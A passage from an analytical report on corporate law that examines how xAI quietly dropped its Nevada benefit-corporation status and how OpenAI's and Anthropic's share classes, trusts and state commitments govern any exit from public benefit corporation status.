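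xAI gave up benefit status a few months after Musk sued OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its founding mission. The timing was awkward, but the cases differ because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, whereas xAI was a for-profit company both before and after the change. At the 2026 trial in the OpenAI case, Musk testified that he had no objection to for-profit AI companies, only to turning a nonprofit into one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He also agreed that operating for profit creates "some safety risk" and that xAI had that risk. The jury sided with OpenAI on May 18, 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

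### How outsiders found out

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, discovered the filings, and CNBC reported the exit in August 2025, about fifteen months after it happened. LASST routinely looks for such information, and its fundraising profile, *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology*, lists public records requests among the research it does to support legal cases.

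In the meantime, even people who followed xAI closely wrongly described it as a public benefit corporation. In May 2025, a year after xAI had given up that status, Fortune (2025) named it alongside Anthropic as an AI company that had chosen to be one. Musk's own lawyer made the same mistake that month in a court filing in the OpenAI case.

SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from Nevada's online business portal dated April 14, 2023, lists two documents for X.AI Corp.: its articles of incorporation (Nevada's name for the charter) and an initial list, both filed on the day the company was formed. The portal classifies the company as a "Domestic Corporation (78)", after the chapter of Nevada law that governs ordinary corporations. Nothing on the page indicates benefit status, although CNBC's account implies that xAI already had it. Anyone who wanted to know had to read the articles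 and check for later amendments.

xAI is not known to have published a benefit report, which was the other possible clue. Nevada requires a benefit corporation to send this report to its shareholders every year and to post it on its website, leaving out only directors' pay and financial or proprietary information. A company without a website must give a free copy to anyone who asks.

That absence is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because at most one report is likely to have fallen due while xAI was a benefit corporation. The report is due within 120 days of the end of the financial year, or whenever the company sends shareholders another annual report. If xAI's financial year was the calendar year, its first report was due by April 29, 2024, and it had given up the status by May 9. If xAI had still been a benefit corporation in May 2025, two reports would have been due by then,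 and a reader who found neither on its website could have begun to suspect that its status had changed.

Nevada law required xAI to measure its performance against a standard developed by an independent organization, but the company did the measuring itself and needed no audit. Its board also had to state whether, in its opinion, the company had failed in any material respect to pursue its purpose. The Decoder had wrongly reported that the law required an outsider to assess xAI's compliance every year. Because it did not, no outside assessor would have noticed that xAI's reports had stopped or never begun.

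Members of the public could not have sued over a missing report either. Nevada law limits such suits to the company, its directors, holders of at least 2% of a class or series of its shares, holders of at least 5% of a parent company, and anyone named in the articles or bylaws. Most of those who could sue were insiders, who may already have known that xAI had given up its benefit status.

### The vote Nevada requires

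To end its benefit status, a Nevada company must delete the statement in its articles that it is a benefit corporation. Chapter 78B requires the deletion to pass by the model statute's "minimum status vote," which is two-thirds of each class or series, including non-voting shares. The legislature has not amended the chapter since adding it in 2013, so these were the rules when xAI left.

| | Nevada benefit corporation | Delaware PBC, August 2015 to July 2020 | Delaware PBC since July 2020 |
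|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving by charter amendment | Two-thirds of each class or series | Two-thirds of the voting stock | Majority of the voting stock |
| Shares that normally have no vote | Counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Selling all the assets outside the usual course of business | Two-thirds of each class or series | Majority | Majority |
| Special right to be paid for dissenting from an amendment to leave | None | None | None |

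A Nevada company's articles or bylaws can make the vote harder to pass, but they cannot waive or weaken these requirements, because the chapter forbids any provision that limits or overrides it.

Nevada law gives shareholders who oppose an exit no more protection than Delaware's did. Under section 78B.110, a shareholder who dissents when a company becomes a benefit corporation can require it to buy their shares at market value. Section 78B.120, which covers ending that status, contains no such right. Section 78B.110 also treats the amendment that makes a company a benefit corporation "as if" it were an action covered by Nevada's general rules on dissent, which suggests that those rules would not otherwise cover it. An xAI shareholder who objected to the exit therefore probably had no right to be bought out.

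The vote may not have required a meeting. The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 92A* (2026), on mergers and similar transactions, allows shareholders to approve a merger by written consent under the state's general corporation law, and they can probably approve a charter amendment the same way.

### Why two-thirds did not stop it

If xAI followed the statute, either Musk held two-thirds of every class and series himself, or other investors held some of those classes and enough of them agreed to the change. It is unclear which happened. Either way, a supermajority vote does not restrain a company whose controller already has that many votes or can get them from investors who do not care about the status.

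SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, now owns xAI, and is an example of a company where a vote by class would make a difference. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed just before the company went public, estimated that Musk would hold 82.4% of the votes after the offering. If SpaceX had a stated benefit and needed two-thirds of its combined votes to drop it, as under Delaware's old rule, Musk could drop it alone.

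Nevada's rule would make that harder. SpaceX has two classes of common stock, and Musk was to hold about 91.6% of Class B, which has ten votes a share. But the figures in the filing imply that he would hold about 11% of Class A, the shares sold to the public. Under a class-by-class rule, he would need the holders of more than half of all Class A shares to join him. This is only an illustration, since SpaceX is a Texas corporation and neither Delaware's nor Nevada's benefit corporation law governs it.

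A class vote can protect outside investors who hold their own class of stock from a controller, but it doesn't protect employees, customers or the public if those investors also want to drop the commitment. Investors in a young AI company that needs a lot of money may see little reason to keep a duty that could complicate a later financing or sale.

The xAI case cannot show that Delaware's 2020 repeal made exits more common. It happened in Nevada, and any exit that meets Nevada's voting requirement would also have met Delaware's old one. If a company has 600 common shares and 300 preferred shares, each with one vote, Nevada requires two-thirds of each class, or at least 400 common and 200 preferred votes. Together these make 600 of 900 votes, the two-thirds that Delaware used to require. If xAI had been a Delaware PBC and the same shareholders had voted the same way, it could have left before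 July 2020 as well as after.

xAI's exit does not show that a two-thirds vote is useless either, because a company that tried to leave and fell short, or never tried because its board expected to lose, would not have made the news.

### What became of the company

Leaving early also made xAI's later deals simpler. Nevada requires the minimum status vote, two-thirds of each class, for any merger that would end a company's benefit status. An ordinary merger needs only a majority of the voting power unless the company's documents or board require more. xAI acquired X, Musk's social media company, on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. SpaceX's filing describes the companies as under common control at the time of these deals. If xAI had still been a benefit corporation in 2026 and the merger had ended that status, the merger would have needed the two-thirds vote. There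 is no evidence that xAI gave up the status to avoid this requirement.

SpaceX listed its shares on June 12, 2026, raising $75 billion. Four days later, SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX's filing had left out key details about the xAI acquisition, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The complaint was about the departure of xAI's co-founders, not xAI's former legal status.

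The business has since changed its name to SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026) reported in July in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. In October, Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, according to Chu (2026) in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*.

### What a Delaware exit would make public

A private PBC in Delaware could give up its benefit status at least as quietly as xAI did. Anyone can order a copy of the certificate of amendment that the company files with the state, but the certificate only has to contain the new wording and a statement that the company adopted it properly.

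Even someone who obtained the document could overlook the removal of a stated benefit. Companies backed by venture capital often replace their whole charter when they raise money, so the removal might be only a few missing lines in a long filing about the rights of preferred stock. A reader would have to compare the new charter with the previous version to notice it.

Delaware also offers outsiders fewer clues than Nevada between filings. A PBC can send its biennial statement to stockholders alone, so outsiders cannot infer anything from the lack of a report on its website. A change of name would be easier to spot, but many PBCs do not have "PBC" in their names.

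Stockholders would receive notice of the exit, though perhaps only afterwards if it passed by written consent. Employees, customers and the people the stated benefit was meant to help have no right to notice. They would depend on a stockholder telling them, or on someone like LASST checking the public record.

A listed company's proxy statement would disclose the exit before it happened, as Allbirds's did. A private PBC could give similar notice if its charter required it to announce any proposed exit and then wait a set period before the vote. Without such a clause, anyone relying on a private company's benefit status has to keep checking its charter.

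## OpenAI: a nonprofit's special stock and commitments to two states

The original nonprofit of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, can veto a change to the stated benefit of the company's for-profit arm, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, founded in 2015 and now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds this veto through a special class of shares, Class N stock. OpenAI Group was formed on October 28, 2025. It was a PBC from the start and never needed a conversion vote, so Delaware's 2020 repeal affects only how it could stop being one. The foundation also made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who reviewed the restructuring because they supervise charities.

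OpenAI's stated benefit, which it calls its mission, is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people.

### The ordinary vote and who holds the stock

Without special terms, the PBC's board could propose deleting the mission, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock could approve the change. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the Foundation as holding 26% of the equity, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%, as of the restructuring's closing in October 2025. Any shares issued since will have changed these figures.

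A holder's share of the equity may also differ from its share of the vote. OpenAI says all its holders own the same type of stock, but Donovan, in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, reports that the charter authorizes 17.9 billion common shares and 5.5 billion preferred shares in several series. The charter could give some of these shares more say over an amendment than others.

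If votes were proportional to equity, Microsoft and the other holders could outvote the Foundation by 74% to 26%, which would have been enough for an exit even under Delaware's old two-thirds rule. The repeal still weakened the Foundation as an ordinary stockholder. To block an exit, it would now need allies with 24% of the votes, up from just over 7% under the old rule. The Foundation and Microsoft could also pass an exit amendment by themselves with 53%, which is less than the two-thirds the old rule required.

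### What needs the Foundation's consent

The California Attorney General (2025) and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation recorded the Foundation's consent rights in a memorandum dated October 27, 2025. As long as the Foundation holds OpenAI's Class N stock, the PBC needs the Foundation's prior written approval for six kinds of action.

| Action that needs the Foundation's approval | Effect on an attempt to leave or change the mission |
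|---|---|
| Amending the PBC's Corporate Governance Guidelines | Little |
| Amending any provision of Article III of the charter, headed "Public Benefit" | Covers any change to the mission |
| Agreeing to or completing a "Deemed Liquidation Event", or selling material assets | Covers most sales of the company or its business |
| Issuing more OpenAI Class N shares | Stops anyone else from acquiring the same rights |
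| Creating or issuing other stock that votes on directors, with exceptions for Class B common stock | Protects the Foundation's choice of directors |
| Changing the charter or bylaws, by merger or otherwise, in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder | Protects the consent rights themselves |

The list includes changes to the mission but not ending PBC status. An ordinary exit would still need the Foundation's approval, because a company stops being a PBC by deleting its stated benefit, and OpenAI's is in Article III. The memorandum mentions no higher stockholder vote for any of the six actions. OpenAI's charter therefore requires the Foundation's consent on top of the ordinary majority vote, and even the holders of all the other stock could not override a refusal.

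This goes well beyond Delaware's statutory class vote, which, after the Fox and Snap decision, an exit would probably not trigger.

The last item on the list expressly covers changes made "by way of merger", but the item on Article III does not. In *Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court treated a merger as separate from a charter amendment with the same effect. OpenAI might therefore try to give up its public benefit status by merging with an empty subsidiary and replacing Article III in the process. Such a merger might not count as a "Deemed Liquidation Event", which usually means a deal in which the existing stockholders cash out or lose control. The Foundation could reply that losing Article III harms the Class N holder in particular, since its right to approve changes to that article would become worthless. The memorandum only summarizes these rights and leaves the details to "definitive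 documents", which may close the gap.

The PBC might instead delete the words "public benefit corporation" from the charter's heading and leave Article III alone. Delaware requires a PBC to have both the heading and a stated benefit, so it is unclear what kind of company would result. The list does not specifically cover this change either.

### Who could propose the amendment

The Foundation's control of the board makes both routes unlikely in practice, because the directors have to initiate any merger or charter amendment. Fried and Reiter (2026) explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that a single share of OpenAI's Class N stock carries a majority of the votes in director elections. The Foundation alone appoints every director of the PBC and can remove any of them.

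The charter does set a special threshold for stockholders other than the Foundation to remove directors. According to Fried and Reiter, holders of two-thirds of the voting power not held by the Foundation can remove up to a third of the board in any 12-month period. With the October 2025 stakes, that would take about 49% of all votes.

Not For Private Gain, a group of former OpenAI staff, lawyers and advocates, campaigned against the restructuring. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes the threshold as two-thirds of the PBC's shareholders and treats the Foundation's 26% as an obstacle to reaching it. On that reading, removal would take about 67% of all votes, or nine-tenths of those the Foundation does not hold.

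The group worries that investors could use this power against directors who seem too devoted to the mission. Fried and Reiter think the power has "little bite", since the Foundation can immediately replace anyone removed with another person of its choice. For a charter amendment, their point matters more than the group's worry, because investors could remove two directors a year from a board of seven for refusing to propose dropping the mission, but could not appoint replacements who would propose it.

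### The mission-only rule on safety

Article III also changes the directors' balancing duty. On "safety and security issues," they must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. If delaying a new model for three months of safety testing would lose $2 billion in sales, directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the lost sales against the risk, but OpenAI's directors could not. Under the charter, following this rule cannot be a breach of duty, so stockholders who lost money could not win damages for it.

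The rule's scope depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. Under the memorandum, these issues include everything decided by the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, a group of Foundation directors who can order the company to halt a model's release. Fried and Reiter expect the rule to apply widely, because many AI projects raise safety questions. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions where profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying. On those matters, directors still balance the three interests as they see fit, and the MPower ruling suggests that a court would rarely interfere.

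A proposal to give up PBC status might itself be a safety and security issue, since it would put the mission-only rule at risk. If so, the directors could recommend it only if they believed it would serve humanity better, not because the shares would be worth more. OpenAI's charter does not settle whether the proposal would be such an issue, and a board that wanted to give up the status could argue that a change of legal form is a matter of corporate finance.

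Deleting Article III would remove the rule. If the company somehow lost PBC status but kept the article, the rule would be open to challenge. The memorandum relies on the section of Delaware law that lets a charter limit a board's powers. But Alexander doubted that a conventional corporation's charter could give its directors duties to anyone besides stockholders, and a rule forbidding them to consider stockholders at all would be even harder to defend.

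The Foundation would keep some influence over safety. The memorandum also requires a contract between the Foundation and the PBC that gives the Foundation's committee the right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. Amending the charter would not by itself end that contract. Without PBC status, OpenAI's directors might be bound to pursue profit, but the committee could still stop them from releasing a model.

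### What the two states would have to be told

Before the Foundation consents to certain changes, it must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice. The changes include any change to the mission in the PBC's charter, a change of control, and any amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its Class N rights. The notice must contain all the material facts, or it does not count as filed. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The list again does not include ending PBC status, but the Foundation would have to give notice if doing so deleted the mission from the charter.

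The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a similar commitment to give advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". According to Not For Private Gain's account of the two agreements, Delaware's notice period is also 21 days.

Neither commitment requires the state's consent. An attorney general who objected would have to persuade the Foundation to refuse or go to court within three weeks, which might leave little time to gather evidence. But a suit would have strong grounds. The Foundation's directors promised California that they would act "in support and furtherance of the Mission", and they have the same duty under charity law. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, here all of humanity. If the Foundation's directors let the PBC drop the mission to please investors,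 either state could argue that they had breached their duty to the charity.

California might also rely on the memorandum's statement that the PBC's mission "will be identical" to the nonprofit's, since changing one without the other seems to break the agreement. OpenAI could answer that this statement describes the company as it stood at the restructuring, and that a duty to give notice of changes makes sense only if changes are possible. The San Francisco Superior Court would decide such a dispute. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

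A more serious weakness is that the Foundation can give up its special stock. All its consent rights depend on holding these Class N shares, and under the memorandum the Foundation's own board decides whether to give them up. Doing so would probably count as a change of control, which requires notice, though the memorandum does not list it. After a surrender, the PBC's stockholders could elect a new board and drop the mission by majority vote. The Foundation directors who gave up the stock would still have to show that doing so advanced the mission.

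Some promises to the states do not depend on PBC status. California requires the PBC to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, while the statute requires only a private statement to stockholders every two years. The promise to California would remain in force even if OpenAI gave up PBC status and the statutory duty ended.

OpenAI also agreed to publish and use the "OpenAI Charter", a statement of principles that is separate from the company's legal charter. In it, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and help it. According to Not For Private Gain, a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter a key concession. But the group points out that the promise would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to legally bind the PBC. OpenAI could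 rewrite the Charter without a stockholder vote, and the six consent rights do not mention it.

### The case that a PBC binds less than nonprofit control

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI's for-profit arm was a limited liability company that the nonprofit managed directly. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that giving up this control would threaten the charity's purpose. After OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC, Not For Private Gain (2025) wrote to both attorneys general that this was not enough. The signatories included Dorff, the law professor who doubts that suits to enforce a PBC's mission can succeed, and two lawyers from LASST, which later uncovered xAI's exit.

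They first argued that the old company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, whereas PBC directors only have to balance the two. Letting the nonprofit appoint and fire directors would not solve this, because every director would have the same legal duty to balance, whether appointed by the nonprofit or by investors.

They also argued that a controlling stockholder has much less power than a manager. It can elect and perhaps remove directors and vote on major transactions, but it does not run the business. This limits the attorneys general, whose authority over charities extends only to what the nonprofit controls. If a PBC's board neglected the mission, the law would leave enforcement to stockholders.

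The mission-only rule and the Foundation's powers over directors and model releases addressed part of this criticism. Not For Private Gain called the result a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal, which would have left the nonprofit with no control, but still a significant step down from the old arrangement.

The critics' remaining worry is that if the PBC proposed to change its mission, largely the same people would recommend the change as PBC directors and decide whether to veto it as Foundation directors. When the PBC began, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI agreed that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize the campaign, told Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* that the overlap significantly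 undermines the power to hire and fire directors. Todor Markov, another former employee, thought that the directors' legal duty to the mission reduced the problem because the attorneys general can enforce it.

The Foundation also has money at stake. Besides its 26%, it has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the PBC's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could make the Foundation favour speed over caution. The same incentive could affect its view of an amendment that investors expected to raise the share price, although its directors could tell themselves that the gain would pay for more charitable work.

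Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, an advocacy group, went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. But the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023. Fried and Reiter recount that about 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days the board reinstated Altman and all but one of its other members agreed to step down. This episode supports Weissman's conclusion better than the reason he gave, because the nonprofit then had the fuller control that critics want back and still could not sustain an unpopular decision.

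The Foundation may find it easier to keep blocking a charter amendment than to stand by a decision to dismiss a chief executive, because it only has to withhold consent and the company carries on as before. But if investors made a large financing conditional on the amendment, the employees' shares might depend on the Foundation's decision, and it could come under similar pressure.

### OpenAI's answer

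OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused another coalition of critics of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. OpenAI mainly argues that the nonprofit remains in control and that the PBC, unlike a conventional corporation, has to advance its mission and consider everyone it affects. It says the overlapping boards avoid "fragmented governance", and calls the structure the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

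In a letter to California's attorney general quoted by Obsolete, OpenAI also wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its nonprofit governance. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, disputed that the old structure, which capped investors' returns at 100 times their money, limited fundraising.

Fried and Reiter partly agree with OpenAI that little has changed, but they see this as a danger to investors. They think the 2025 structure is very similar to the old one, because self-appointed directors still control the business and PBC duties do little to make them protect profits. They cite Ben & Jerry's as a warning. In 2021 its independent directors announced, over the objections of its owner, Unilever, that they did not intend to renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever lost billions in market value in the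 dispute that followed, and eventually gave the licensee permanent rights to sell there. Fried and Reiter fear that OpenAI's Foundation could similarly hurt investors and its own cause, though they doubt it will happen soon.

Fried and Reiter ask whether investors can restrain the Foundation, and they mostly cannot. Not For Private Gain asks whether the Foundation can make the company put the mission first, and its power to do that outside safety matters is clearly weaker than before. The old structure may not have protected the mission itself from change any better than the new one does. That structure ended when the nonprofit's board unanimously approved the restructuring and two attorneys general chose not to object. Much the same people would decide whether OpenAI could leave PBC status.

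### Listing plans in 2026

OpenAI is not known to have changed its mission clause or the Foundation's Class N rights in 2026. In May, a judge dismissed Musk's suit to unravel the restructuring after a jury found that he had sued too late. The following month, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September, Altman ruled out listing that year and cited the work needed on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on December 1 that the company was seeking up to $20 billion from investors at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, after weaker interest than it had expected.

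Raising $20 billion at that valuation would dilute existing holders by about 1.6%, reducing a 26% stake to roughly 25.6%. A listing would probably dilute the Foundation further and leave it with fewer ordinary votes on any amendment. Its veto would stay the same because it depends on holding OpenAI's Class N stock, not on a percentage of the equity.

Going public would have a bigger effect on who can sue. At a private company worth $1.25 trillion, stockholders must together own about $25 billion of stock to enforce the balancing duty, and few besides the Foundation and Microsoft are likely to own that much. Once the company is listed, $2 million of stock would be enough. Investors who cared about the mission could then sue a board that proposed to abandon it, and investors who wanted more profit could sue a board they thought had neglected their interests.

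Companies often rewrite their charters before going public, and underwriters or large investors may press OpenAI to reduce the Foundation's vetoes. Any such change would need the Foundation's approval and 21 days' notice to California.

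## Anthropic: a founder majority and a trust-elected board

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, is a Delaware PBC whose shares have traded on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026. Its stated public benefit is developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Seven co-founders control 50.1% of the general stockholder vote through a single share, so under Delaware's default rule they could approve giving up PBC status even if every other stockholder objected. But the board would have to propose the change first, and an independent trust elects most of the directors.

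Anthropic (2026) reported that it received about $91.6 billion from the offering, at $83 a share. Shortly before, the Reuters story *Who controls powerful AI?*, published by KSL, gave an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, which would make Anthropic the world's most valuable PBC.

### Who holds which votes

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for the listing, describes five classes of common stock.

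| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On certain limited matters only | No |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
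| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The general vote covers matters that go to all stockholders, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose and, normally, charter amendments. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that new stock cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%. Anthropic sold 1.1 billion new Class A shares in the offering, and could sell ten times as many without the founders losing their majority.

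The seven are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, Daniela Amodei, the president, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Founder LLC votes its share as a majority of the seven decides, so any four can direct its vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder, is not a member.

Anthropic's Class N stock gives large partners such as Amazon and Google a financial stake without a vote. At the time of the offering, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies bought another $26 billion of it. After the Fox and Snap decision, Class N holders would probably also have no class vote on whether Anthropic stops being a public benefit corporation.

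The Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, four of which were filled in late October. It elects four of the seven directors, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a copy of a Reuters story on a draft of the filing. The holders of the Class F and Class A stock elect the other three, who are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a director the draft did not name.

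### The stockholder vote on an exit

An amendment to end PBC status needs a majority of the outstanding voting power, which Founder LLC holds alone. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote". That would include a vote on the stated benefit.

Under the rule that Delaware repealed in 2020, the founders would have needed 66.7% of the votes. Their special share would have left them 16.6 percentage points short, so they would also have needed about a third of Class A's 49.9 points.

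The founders could have supplied some of those votes themselves. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, or about 1.7 billion in all. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. On those figures, the founders own about a tenth of the company and at least that fraction of Class A, which gives them about 5 points of the general vote. They would then have needed about 12 more points, or around a quarter of the Class A votes held by others.

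The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock. This would reduce their Class A votes, but perhaps by less than 80%, because some recipients may let a founder keep voting the shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the exhibits to the filing include two irrevocable proxies that give Dario Amodei the votes of charitable stockholders. The founders' 50.1% does not depend on these shares.

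| Rule for an exit | What the vote would require at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Delaware, August 2013 to July 2015 | Two-thirds of each class, including the Trust's single share |
| Delaware, August 2015 to July 2020 | The founders' share and 16.6 of the 49.9 Class A points |
| Delaware since July 2020 | The founders' share alone |
| The same rule after the founders' share lapses | A majority of all Class A shares |

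Delaware's original rule, which required a separate vote of every class, would have protected Anthropic's mission best. The Trust, as the only holder of Class T, could have stopped Anthropic from ceasing to be a public benefit corporation by withholding its one vote. So could holders of just over a third of Anthropic's Class N stock, whose interests are mostly commercial. Nevada's current rule for benefit corporations would have much the same effect.

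The 2015 rule would have given public investors a usable veto. If a fifth of the Class A shares were not voted, about 59% of the Class A votes cast would have been enough to defeat the founders. Under the current rule, Class A shareholders could not block the founders even if they all voted no.

That comparison may exaggerate what the repeal took away. Anthropic designed the founders' share in 2026, when it knew that a majority could pass a charter amendment. According to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the arrangement. If Delaware had still required two-thirds, the company might have asked for a share with 67% of the vote, but investors might have resisted.

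### The board has to propose it

The board must propose any charter amendment, so the founders would need four of seven votes on a full board. Even if the Amodeis and the third director were in favour, they would need the vote of at least one director the Trust elected. The Trust can also remove the directors it elected, so it could replace anyone who seemed ready to vote with the founders, provided it acted before the board voted.

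It would still take only six people to end Anthropic's PBC status under the default rule. The Amodeis and two other co-founders would direct the Class F share, and the Amodeis and two other directors, one of them elected by the Trust, would approve the change on the board.

An empty board seat could make it easier still. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found that one of the Trust's four seats was vacant in early October. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie on the board if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the offering charter kept that rule and the seat stayed empty, the three other directors could tie with the Trust's three, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break the tie. The Trust could prevent this by filling the seat.

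The Trust's power over an exit is therefore indirect. OpenAI's nonprofit can refuse consent to a mission change even after the board and the stockholders have approved it. At Anthropic, under the default rule, the Trust has no further say once the board has voted. It has to rely on the directors it chose to vote against an exit, and those directors must use their own judgment rather than follow the trustees' instructions. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy.

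The same arrangement limits the Trust. Its four directors could propose an amendment rewriting the stated benefit, but Founder LLC could defeat it alone because Class A has only 49.9% of the votes. The founders and at least some of the Trust's directors therefore have to agree to any amendment that would weaken or strengthen the mission.

Public stockholders who lost the vote could still sue. Because Anthropic is listed, investors with $2 million of stock (about 24,100 shares at the offering price) can bring a claim over the balancing duty. But a court would probably defer to the directors, as with Tripadvisor's move to Nevada, because the Class F share pays nothing and the founders would gain from an exit only through their Class A stock.

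### If the founders disagree or leave

When no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes. This could happen if one founder left and the other six split three to three.

Such a deadlock would let the public investors decide and would also lower the support needed among them. Suppose holders of 80% of the Class A stock vote on an exit. If the founders' share splits in the same proportions as those votes, the exit passes with about 56% of them. Without the founders' share to offset the unvoted shares, it would need 62.5%.

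According to Ya Libnan, a founder leaves Founder LLC if they quit Anthropic, die, sell too many shares or are removed for "cause". But Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still keep a say. The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company. The draft that Reuters saw also counted founders' successors, which could delay the lapse considerably.

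After the lapse, Class A would have the whole general vote, and because of the repeal, Anthropic could stop being a public benefit corporation with the approval of a majority of the Class A stock instead of two-thirds. The Trust would still elect most of the directors who decide whether to propose that change, because its power to elect them has no expiry date.

The board would also divide at that point into three groups with three-year terms. Anthropic has also planned for the Trust losing its Class T share. KSL reports that if someone outside the mission obtained it, directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose".

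If both special shares fail, PBC status is the last safeguard. It is weak under the default rule, because a new board could propose deleting the PBC provisions and a majority of Class A could approve. Staggered terms would only slow investors who wanted to replace the board for that purpose.

### What Anthropic's charter could add

Anthropic's charter could make it harder to stop being a public benefit corporation by requiring two-thirds of the general vote, a separate majority vote of Class A stock, or the Trust's consent. Under any of these requirements, the founders could not provide all the required stockholder approval on their own.

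The cover summary of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) mentions no special vote for ending PBC status or changing the stated benefit, but a cover page would not normally include that detail. Any such requirement should appear in the charter. Rijo lists five charter and bylaw documents among the exhibits, along with the agreements that govern the Trust and Founder LLC. The statutory majority is the only rule established here, and a stricter clause in those documents would override it.

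Searching the charter only for the words "public benefit corporation" could miss other provisions that restrict an exit. A clause like OpenAI's, which protects the article containing the stated benefit, would stop an ordinary exit, though it would also need to cover mergers and conversions. A general requirement that two-thirds of stockholders approve any charter amendment would also work, even if it didn't mention the mission.

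Employees might have a vote through their Class E stock, which Popular AI describes as carrying a vote on "specified protections". If PBC status were among them, the founders would need support from their staff. Rijo reports that employees lose this stock if they go to work for a rival, so the votes should stay with people who have some reason to care how Anthropic behaves. But employees who own Class A shares or options could also gain if Anthropic gave up PBC status and investors liked the change.

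### Altering the Trust

Accounts of Anthropic's governance often cite the supermajority votes required to change the Trust. Ending PBC status takes a separate vote, which does not necessarily require a supermajority.

When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it called it an experiment and wanted to be able to correct mistakes. It expected most changes to be made by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. It also created "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the Trust gained the right to elect more directors.

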